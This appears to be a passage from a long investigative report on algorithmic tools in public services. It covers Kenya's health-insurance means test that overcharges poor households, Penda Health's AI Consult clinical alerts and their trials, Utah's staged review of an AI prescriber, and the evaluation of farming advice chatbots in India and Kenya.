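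In Togo, people the model missed got no money, but in Kenya the harm from an exclusion error depends on its size. If the model places a household from the 39th percentile at the 41st, that counts as an exclusion error, but the household's bill barely changes. If the model places it at the 70th, the household could face a bill it can't pay. The error rates don't measure how much poor households are overpaying.

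The model overestimated the incomes of two households in the survey. An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. The model predicted a higher income for them partly because they had a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational training, and their premium would have been more than 2.5 times the right amount. In Meru County, a young farmhand who lives alone walks four kilometres to work. She had electricity and had finished high school, and the model predicted almost twice her real income.

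The farmhand's case fits a broader pattern. Households with electricity are less likely to be poor, so the model raises its prediction for all of them, including the poor ones. The same happens to poor households in richer counties and to those headed by someone who finished secondary school. Poor households made up mostly of women were also more likely to be classed as not poor. An overall error rate would not show these differences.

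Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that its reconstruction has limits. SHA may clean the data or adjust the predictions in ways it didn't disclose. The test also uses answers given to trained survey staff, whereas real applicants fill in an online form, often with help, and may misreport what they own. SHA says it tries to take some answers from government databases instead. If many people understate their possessions, actual premiums will be lower than in the test. The journalists did not compare the model with other ways of setting premiums, so their results can't show that a flat fee or a system based on village elders would be fairer.

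### The repair that did worse

The team also tested IDinsight's proposed repair, which replaced the single regression with two steps. One model would sort households into low, middle and high income, and then a separate model for each tier would place them in a narrower income band. The system would also apply some fixed rules, such as moving a household to the KSh 5,000 to 10,000 band if its head was retired or not working.

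The changes made predictions less accurate, and a larger share of low-income households were overcharged. The original regression placed 54% in the correct band, compared with 47% for the two-step version. Some households that should have paid the KSh 300 minimum would have paid 800 or more.

This result is worse than the 7% improvement IDinsight promised, but the two tests used different data. IDinsight had collected new data because it thought the 2021 survey was out of date and contained too few poor households. The journalists tested the repair on households from the 2021 survey. A model adjusted to Kenya in 2024 could do worse on that survey but better on real applicants. IDinsight told the journalists that it had supplied recommendations and new data to reduce the risk of overcharging, and that its contract did not cover continuously improving the model's overall performance.

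It is also unclear whether SHA used the repair. IDinsight delivered the code in September 2024, but SHA's disclosure more than a year later described the original regression.

### SHA's defence

In its reply, reported by Nairobi Leo, SHA first argued that the old system was unfair. An informal worker earning KSh 10,000 a month paid a flat KSh 500, or 5% of income, while someone earning KSh 1 million paid KSh 1,700, or 0.17%. Now both should pay 2.75%, subject to the minimum. SHA says that 54% of formally employed contributors pay less than before.

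It also argued that other countries, including Colombia and Indonesia, use proxy means tests to identify vulnerable people, and that universities, research institutions and development partners had contributed to Kenya's test. It said some of the criticisms concerned parts of the model that were still under development and did not affect current premiums.

The comparison with the old fund is a strong argument for charging people according to income. Whether poor families benefit depends on how well SHA can estimate their income. At 2.75% of predicted income, a family earning KSh 10,000 a month pays more than the old fee of KSh 500 if the model predicts that it earns more than about KSh 18,200.

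SHA also reported that monthly premiums are KSh 300 to 500 for 45% of assessed informal households and KSh 501 to 850 for another 47% (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). SHA presents the combined 92% as evidence that the model protects poorer households.

But a list of premiums can't show whether they are right. The household in the earlier example, which should pay 330 but is billed 825, would be among the 92%. The figures also show that more than half of assessed households owe more than the old flat fee. Many of them may be able to afford it, and making better-off informal workers pay more was one aim of the reform. To check whether the premiums are right, SHA would need to compare them with what a sample of these households actually consumes.

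SHA's more technical defence is that it groups similar households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each, to protect them from overestimates. Suppose one band runs from KSh 20,000 to 30,000. The family that earns 12,000 but is predicted to earn 30,000 would then pay 550 instead of 825. If SHA applies this discount consistently, the reconstructed model overstates how much people are overcharged. The family would still pay two-thirds more than the 330 it owes, because the discount only lowers its premium to the lowest rate in the wrong band.

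### What a premium costs a poor family

Grace (not her real name), a community health volunteer in Nairobi, says most of the people she registers are billed KSh 650 a month. The Elephant calculates that this can take 10% or more of the income of someone below the poverty line. That seems right for a person living alone, since the urban line was KSh 7,193 a month in 2021. But the premium covers a household, while the model predicts consumption per person, so the poverty line must also be per person. A family of four exactly at the line would have about KSh 28,800 a month and should pay about KSh 790. Whether KSh 650 is too much depends on the size of the family and how far below the line it is.

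SHA also makes premiums harder to pay by collecting a year's worth at once. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living near a Nairobi landfill, broke her leg and needed an operation. The model set her premium at KSh 650 a month, and the hospital told her to pay KSh 7,800 for the full year. Friends raised less than half. She had the operation a week later but couldn't afford further payments or aftercare. Even at the minimum premium she would have needed KSh 3,600 at once, so a more accurate model would have solved only part of her problem.

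The insurance can be worth a great deal to families who do pay. President William Ruto told parliament in November 2026 that the scheme had paid KSh 966,000 for a kidney transplant for a small-scale farmer who contributes KSh 840 a month. That equals about 96 years of her contributions. A family that can't afford an inflated premium loses this protection altogether, so setting its premium too high is much like refusing to cover it.

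### Whether appeals can correct the errors

SHA says, as Khaoya did, that people who think their premium is wrong can appeal. The appeal process is built into the means-testing software, and SHA promised a "prompt response". Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, struggled to pay while she was pregnant and tried the automated appeal line. Lighthouse Reports found that it turned her down without giving a reason.

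One rejected appeal doesn't establish how the process usually works, and SHA's statement, as Nairobi Leo reported it, gave no figures for appeals made or won. SHA may not be able to handle appeals from everyone with a good case. It had 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector in March 2026. If 40% of them are poor and the model classes 39% of those as not poor, about two million people could have grounds for appeal. Few agencies could review that many cases individually, and SHA seems especially unlikely to manage it, since it adopted a formula because it couldn't assess every household's income.

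Reviewing them automatically would be faster but might achieve little. If an applicant ticked the wrong box, correcting it will change the prediction. But if her answers were true, rerunning the model would be as pointless as in Togo, and someone would have to look at her earnings, debts or food spending.

In its May 2026 statement, SHA said it was making appeals simpler, with clearer decisions, shorter deadlines, alternative dispute resolution, and help for people who can't appeal digitally. These would be improvements, especially if the decisions show people which answers raised their premium.

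### Since the investigation

The means test remains in use. In July 2026, Ruto announced that he planned to abandon the separate means test for university funding. Senator Boni Khalwale asked him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and bring back the old fund, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). In November the health ministry was still defending the scheme. Its explainer, published in allAfrica's *How SHA Works* (2026), lists cross-subsidy and government support for vulnerable households among the scheme's principles. Undercharging the wealthiest informal households while overcharging the poorest weakens both principles.

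Few members are paying. Capital FM's *Only 1 in 6 SHA members actively contributing despite 32m registration* (2026) reported 32.18 million registered members in July, and by November the government's figure was 33.7 million. Being registered does not mean having active cover, as the fact-checking organisation Africa Check explains in allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026).

The "1 in 6" figure understates the payment rate, because the total appears to include dependants, who don't pay separately. In March 2026, SHA had 4.78 million active contributors among 16.81 million principal members, or 28%. The rate in the informal sector is probably much lower. SHA had 4.2 million salaried members, whose employers deduct premiums automatically. If nearly all of them were active, about 600,000 of the 12.6 million informal members were paying, or roughly 5%. Even if a quarter of the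 salaried members had lapsed, the informal rate would be about 13%.

Inflated premiums are unlikely to be the only cause. Few informal workers joined the old fund either, many people put off insurance until they are ill, and some hospitals have turned SHA patients away because the authority owed them money. But SHA could check its own records to see whether, among households that gave similar answers about their possessions, those with higher premiums are less likely to pay.

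A court has since ruled on part of SHA's finances, though not on the means test. Kahenda's *SHA's 2 per cent hospital deduction sparks court battle over digital project* reports that hospitals pay a 2% fee on their insurance claims towards the KSh 104 billion digital system. A surgeon, Benjamin Gikenyi, challenged the fee, and in November 2026 the High Court declared it unconstitutional because the government had not consulted the public adequately. allAfrica's *High Court Declares 2pc Hims Fee Deducted From Sha Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judge gave the government 120 days to correct this and ordered no refunds. The government must explain how it calculated any new fee, but the ruling doesn't require it to give families a similar explanation of their premiums, which they don't have.

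SHA has also begun sending staff to people's homes in a month-long campaign that runs until 15 December 2026. The visits cover registration, contribution records and flexible payment arrangements, according to allAfrica's *SHA Commences Door-to-Door Nationwide Registration and Compliance Drive* (2026). Paying in instalments could help someone in Peris Nduta's position. The visits are mainly meant to get people to register and pay, but the same teams could ask a random sample of families what they spend and compare the answers with the model's predictions. That would provide some of the current data that IDinsight said SHA needed before the launch.

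## Kenya's clinics: a language model that checks clinicians' decisions

In 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions. The clinician examines the patient and chooses a treatment, and the tool comments on what the clinician has written. Kenya's health insurance agency, by contrast, bills families using a prediction that no official has checked against their real circumstances.

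The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network that mostly serves low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Its patients generally see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and then treat people on their own. Clinical officers also provide much of Kenya's public primary care, but Penda gives its officers more support than most public clinics could. It has kept electronic records since 2017, audits its clinicians' work and has a quality team that can look up any alert. The case therefore shows how oversight works under unusually good conditions.

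### From a typed note to an alert

Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The current version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record and moves on (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Those fields cover the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines.

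The record system then sends everything entered so far, except the patient's name and other identifiers, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Penda's standing instructions to the model summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of problems of different severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

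In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She got a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She could have ignored the alert, and the model could not have produced it if nobody had recorded the boy's heart rate.

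Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to decide what should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs did, but early versions also showed red for so many missing details of the patient's history that clinicians might have started ignoring the alerts, so Penda relaxed the threshold for patient history.

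### Fewer errors in the records

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. To identify errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

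| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | Main period (from March) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These reductions are from a very high error rate. The published figures imply that, in the main period, the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

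OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. The doctors often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. Their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of the tool's effect than to have created a false one.

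A bigger problem is that the doctors judged the clinicians' records rather than the care itself. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for colleagues without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer could improve her score just by typing more. This may partly explain why history-taking improved most. But the doctors also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group, which longer notes don't explain as easily.

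The table also shows how much the tool's effect grew after the first month, when the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to be statistically significant. Penda noticed that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. For the other half of the clinicians, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them, which let Penda compare the two groups. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing clinicians the alerts had changed little.

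In March Penda began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, and coaches contacted clinicians who weren't using it well. Clinicians also learned how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, so the drop can't all be credited to coaching. Still, a health ministry that bought the software without paying for this kind of support might get results closer to those of the first month.

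### The trial that followed patients

Four days after that study ended, researchers began enrolling patients in a trial at Penda's 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in mid-2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

The main outcome was how many patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. A failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

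Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit.

The adjusted result favours the tool while the raw one doesn't, which may be because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at Zimmerman the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. NPR described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though not a statistically significant one. It would be more accurate to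 say that the tool may have prevented some failures, but the trial was too small to tell.

The tool clearly improved the records. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a doctor would rate the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But the researchers found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as antibiotics for fever or treatment for high blood pressure, though some of those comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

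Reviewers attributed none of the six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### How both results can be true

The 2025 study counted errors in records, while the trial counted patients who did badly. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated, yet only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic have an illness that will pass whatever the clinician does.

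Some errors may make the outcome look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine. A mother who wants an antibiotic for her child's cold may be satisfied when she gets one. A clinic that judged its care by how many patients went elsewhere would then reward bad prescribing.

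The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. Its organisers added no incentives for clinicians to follow the alerts. Many of the clinicians who went without the tool had probably used it in the earlier study and might have remembered what they learned from it. They also worked alongside colleagues who still had it.

But the biggest limitation was size. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A more realistic improvement might be from 2.0% to 1.8%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

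n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.020 and 0.018, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.000004, or about 73,000 patients per group. Detecting a halving takes about 2,300 per group, because the difference between the rates is five times larger and the formula divides by its square.

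These numbers assume that patients' results are independent. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the trial's planners multiplied their sample size by 1.5. Doing the same here gives about 219,000 patients in total, which would take more than five years to enrol at the trial's pace. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000.

### What a clinic can measure instead

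The same arithmetic applies if the tool does harm. Suppose an update to the model raised treatment failures from 2.0% to 2.2%. Penda, which has 400,000 visits a year, would have about 800 more failures annually, but detecting the increase would take about 81,000 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering. A single clinic that sees 40 patients a day would need 11 years to see enough patients for both groups.

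A health ministry could combine data from many clinics, but it would also need comparable clinics that don't use the tool, and staff to find out what happened to patients. In the 2025 study, about 60% of patients didn't respond to Penda's routine follow-up call. So neither a clinic nor a ministry can rely on patient outcomes alone to tell whether such a tool is safe.

They can learn more from process measures, which track what the software and the clinicians do. Errors in records are so common that even small samples are informative. By the same formula, detecting the fall in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues found would take about 750 visits per group before adjusting for clustering, roughly a hundredth of the number needed for patient outcomes.

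The most useful measure is probably the error rate in a random sample of records, including those the tool graded green. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Errors were more common when the alert was more severe, but a reviewer who checked only the red alerts would not see the errors the tool had missed.

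Reviewers can also rate the advice itself. In the trial, a panel of doctors examined the advice behind 1,000 red alerts. They judged about 92% of it safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

A third measure is the share of visits that end with a red alert unresolved. The software can count these automatically, and shadow mode provides a baseline. But the share can fall without care improving if clinicians learn which words make an alert go away. In India, pressure to raise face-match rates led some nutrition workers to remove women from their lists, and a target for red alerts could similarly distort clinical notes.

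Having another language model do all the reviewing would be risky for the same reason. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the visits in the 2025 study, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who had been getting feedback from one language model might have learned to write notes that another would rate highly. But GPT-4.1's ratings agreed with the doctors' slightly more often than the doctors' agreed with each other, so the model could help a clinic with few doctors if people regularly checked some of its ratings.

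Finally, a clinic has to know whether clinicians are seeing the alerts. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, two of which involved deaths. One of the patients who died was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, when red alerts didn't display reliably and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

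The other patient who died was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The software was running in shadow mode, so the clinician did not see the several red alerts it raised about the patient's heart and lungs. Twelve reports are far too few to compare death rates, but they revealed faults that Penda could fix.

### The clinician as safeguard

AI Consult relies on clinicians to reject bad advice and act on good advice. Officials in Telangana tended to trust the software over the applicant in front of them, but at Penda the better-documented problem is clinicians not acting on good advice.

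The trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their decisions unjustified. In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice, since only 232 decisions ignored it completely. Clicking "acknowledge", or even changing one item on the prescription, is therefore weak evidence that a clinician has dealt with the problem.

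Clinicians sometimes have good reasons to override an alert. One complained to Korom and colleagues that the tool gave a red alert for prescribing an injection, even though the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If that clinician stood by the injection, Penda would count the visit as an unresolved red alert, just as if the clinician had ignored a real danger. Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts encourages them to obey the tool, which is mostly good for patients but makes it harder to override the few alerts that are wrong. Asking for a short reason with each override would help reviewers distinguish justified overrides from ignored dangers, but it would add typing.

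Over-reliance is harder to detect. A clinician who sees a green tick might stop thinking about the case, and the doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green treatment grade. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. That makes it a useful assistant, but people tend to stop checking advice that is seldom wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the tool teaches clinicians. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which its first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the rest. Those who saw the alerts may have become better at medicine, or just better at writing notes that don't trigger them. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance could erode clinicians' skills. Penda could test this by switching the tool to shadow mode for experienced users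 and seeing whether their error rate rises, if it is willing to withhold alerts from them for a while.

Reading alerts also takes time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, or about one fewer patient per hour. The trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so it is uncertain how much time the tool adds. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. A clinician in a crowded public clinic might have even less time per patient, and closing an alert is the quickest way to deal with it.

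In the trial, clinicians kept full responsibility for managing their patients. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which also regulates medical devices, has only about half of its approved staff. It decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so it doesn't examine the tool. The clinicians responsible for catching the tool's mistakes can't see how it was built or tested.

Keeping clinicians responsible makes some sense, because only the clinician has examined the patient. But Penda wrote the instructions, a software company built the record system and OpenAI supplied the model, and a fault in any of these could mislead every clinician at once. The alert logs could also be used against clinicians, since they record who closed a red alert but not how many other patients were waiting. Keeping clinicians responsible also doesn't settle whether a court would hold Penda or its suppliers liable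 for bad advice.

### Utah's staged review

In a pilot in Utah, in the United States, a physician checks an AI system's decisions instead. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

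Reviewing this many cases will catch common errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, and if there are none in the first 500, it could still be 0.6%. Such rates may be acceptable for acne creams, but they would not be for treating babies with breathing problems.

Before building the current version of AI Consult, Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the previous version and found no unsafe advice. The trial's panel later judged 4.2% of the advice behind red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The panel reviewed a different version and only its most serious alerts, so the tool may not have got worse. But finding no unsafe advice in 100 cases is not strong evidence that the true rate is below 3%.

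Even so, Utah's approach has an advantage over telling clinicians that they are responsible. The state approved a schedule that requires someone to review the AI's decisions, and supervision loosens only after the system gets through the early cases. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board similarly reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping, but its work ended with the trial. A clinic that adopts the tool for everyday use, or replaces GPT-4o with a newer model, has no such review unless it sets one up or a regulator requires one.

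### Horizon 1000

Many more clinics may soon face these problems. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). Cullinan (2026) reports in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* that the project starts in Rwanda and is due to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

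The rollout is at an early stage. Rwanda planned to test the technology in more than 50 clinics, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). In July 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) still described the project as a pilot, with the 1,000 clinics as a goal. It is unclear how many clinics are using the tools.

The plans for monitoring are also unclear. OpenAI will supply the technology and the Gates Foundation will oversee its introduction with African governments, according to Nation's *AI to the rescue*. OpenAI promised to learn "openly" and to measure success by what improves care for patients and health workers. But its announcement didn't commit the partners to publishing error rates, reporting harm or stopping under particular conditions. Agreements with individual governments may cover these things, but patients and outside researchers would need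 to know the terms.

The safeguards could be weaker than Penda's. Rwanda wants decision-support tools for its more than 60,000 community health workers, who generally have much less training than clinical officers and would find it harder to recognise bad advice. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, also pointed out when the project was announced that many African clinics lack internet access and some lack power. A clinic can't receive alerts from a remote model when its connection is down.

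PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a "silent" trial under way in Rwanda of how well language models answer health questions, including questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the Kenyan trial, intends this as a step before using such a tool in care. Like Penda's shadow mode, it can expose bad answers before they reach a patient.

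A separate programme, Evidence for AI in Health, has $60 million for evaluations, more than the entire Horizon 1000 commitment. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP* says the first call for proposals covers decision-support tools for frontline workers. Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa* (2026) reported that the programme began in February 2026 and will fund evaluations over three years, so some results could arrive after Horizon 1000 is supposed to have reached all its clinics. Clinics also need to keep checking after an evaluation ends, because models and staff change.

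The Gates Foundation funded the Kenyan trial and is paying for both the rollout and the evaluations. It has an interest in the tools succeeding, though the trial's researchers published a weaker result than its supporters had hoped for.

Horizon 1000 is big enough to measure patient outcomes in a way that Penda couldn't. If 1,000 clinics each saw 40 patients a day, they would see 219,000 patients in less than a week. Assigning whole clinics would require a larger sample, but still a feasible one. The partners could introduce the tools in a random order, as Jharkhand did with its fingerprint scanners, and compare clinics that have them with those still waiting. They would have to plan this before the rollout, because they would have no comparison group once every clinic had the tools.

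They could probably afford some continuing checks too. The $50 million averages $50,000 per clinic, including technology and support. At the Kenyan trial's cost of 4 cents per patient, a clinic seeing 40 people a day would spend less than $600 a year to run the model. Power, internet access and training will cost much more, but reviewing a few hundred records a year is cheap by comparison.

This work may be harder to fund in the long run. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) notes that earlier technology projects in developing countries struggled once their initial funding ran down. The Gates Foundation has since promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools in health, farming and education, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). If governments later take over the cost, they may keep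 paying for the software because clinicians use it every day, but drop the reviewers because patients wouldn't notice their absence.

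## India and Kenya: chatbots that advise farmers

A farmer who asks a chatbot about a sick crop often has nobody to check the answer, and she may act on it the same day. In a Nairobi clinic, by contrast, a trained clinician can reject bad advice from AI Consult.

Farmer.Chat is one of the best-documented farming chatbots. Digital Green, a non-profit known for training farmers through videos, launched it in Kenya in October 2023 and also offers it in India, Ethiopia and Nigeria. By early 2026 it had handled more than 1.5 million questions. It isn't a government service, but its Kenyan users include advisers employed by the agriculture ministry. India's government has since launched its own assistant, Bharat-VISTAAR.

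### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a rice farmer in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India, asks Farmer.Chat in Hindi how much imidacloprid, a common insecticide, to spray against planthoppers. In Digital Green's test materials, the right dose for one formulation is 0.5 millilitres per litre of water, so a 15-litre backpack sprayer would need 7.5 millilitres.

Speech recognition software first turns her recording into text. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong in five such chatbots, including Farmer.Chat, that the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and Bihar. The software mistook some Hindi speakers' pronunciation of "mushroom" for a word meaning mosquitoes, so a farmer asking about mushrooms got an irrelevant answer. If the software mistakes the insecticide's name for another product's,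 every later step will deal with the wrong chemical.

Other software translates the text into English, because most good farming material is in English. Hindi speakers write the word for paddy as "dhaan" or "dhan", and two of the best translation tools mistranslate some spellings as "money". A farmer would probably notice an answer about money and ask again. Translating the name of one pest as another is more dangerous, because the answer would still sound sensible.

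According to *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024), a language model then identifies what she wants to know and uses the earlier conversation to rewrite her question. If her previous question was about her vegetables, the rewritten one could name the wrong crop, and the answer could then give the wrong dose.

Next, the software searches a library of research papers, crop guides, lists of banned chemicals and other material from sources that experts have vetted. It stores each passage as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those for the question. A passage about a stronger formulation of imidacloprid would be very close in meaning but give a different dose. In a test of more than 1,000 questions, 71% of the retrieved content was relevant.

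The language model writes its answer from these passages, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This lets reviewers trace an answer back to a document, but Collis and colleagues warn that it isn't a full safety mechanism, because the search can retrieve the wrong passage and the model can still make things up. If the model wrote 5 millilitres per litre instead of 0.5, the farmer would put 75 millilitres into her sprayer, which could damage the crop and contaminate the surrounding land.

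Finally, the software translates the answer into Hindi and reads it aloud. Either step could drop a decimal point, and a farmer listening on an ordinary phone line has no written number to check. One Kenyan farmer asked Digital Green not to use "a lot of mathematics", since some farmers never went to school.

Testing the components separately can miss failures that appear when they work together. For Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, Digital Green and its partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained what was then the best available speech recogniser. Performance fell sharply once they added translation. The likely cause is the marks above some Gikuyu vowels, which the recogniser and other models write differently. Small differences in these marks greatly change the translation.

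### How experts check the answers

The most direct way to check a chatbot is to ask it questions that agronomists have already answered. By April 2025, Digital Green had 5,000 such question-and-answer pairs for Bihar. Collis and colleagues also built a set of 114 questions, some drawn from nearly 29,000 that farmers had asked. Agronomists rated several language models very highly on these questions, with no statistically significant differences between them. These results are encouraging, but they do little to help a developer choose the safest model.

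Staff also read logs of real conversations, which contain questions that no test writer thought of, but they can read only a sample. Users can rate each answer with a thumbs up or down. These ratings are less useful for spotting a wrong dose, because a farmer who asks about a dose probably doesn't know the right one.

Singh and colleagues reported in 2024 that Farmer.Chat answered about 75% of questions. Two-thirds of the unanswered questions concerned topics its library didn't cover. Declining to answer is often the right response when a farmer asks for a dose that the documents don't give, though developers naturally want to leave fewer questions unanswered.

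They also had a language model score each answer for "faithfulness", meaning whether its statements agree with the retrieved passages. Nearly 80% of answers scored high. But the score doesn't measure whether the passages themselves are correct, so an answer that repeats the dose in an old manual gets a perfect score even if the government has since banned the product.

DG-EVAL, a method developed by another team at Digital Green, compares a model's answers with experts' answers. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) split both answers into single facts, such as one dose or one date. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that the model included. Precision is the share of the model's facts that match the expert's. The method separately counts contradictions, such as a different dose or "spray" where the expert wrote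 "do not spray".

The table applies this to two invented answers to the farmer's question.

| Expert's fact | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Use 0.5 ml per litre | 5 ml per litre | Included |
| Aim at the base of the plants | Included | Included |
| Wear gloves and a mask | Included | Missing |
| Drain the field first | Missing | Missing |
| Leave enough time before harvest | Missing | Missing |
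| *Facts not on the expert's list* | Spray in the evening | Spray in the evening; repeat if the insects return |
| **Recall** | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| **Precision** | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| **Contradictions** | 1 | 0 |

The two answers have the same recall and precision, but only answer A would make the farmer use ten times the right dose. A developer who looked only at those scores would miss the most important difference between the answers.

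Precision also falls when the chatbot makes true statements that the expert left out. Spraying in the evening may be good advice, but it lowers both scores here. A precision of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the advice is false.

### What DG-EVAL found

The team compared ordinary language models with versions trained further on expert-checked facts, using 1,197 test questions from Bihar.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
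|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on expert-checked facts | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o, trained on a larger mix of expert and synthetic data | 58.7% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% |

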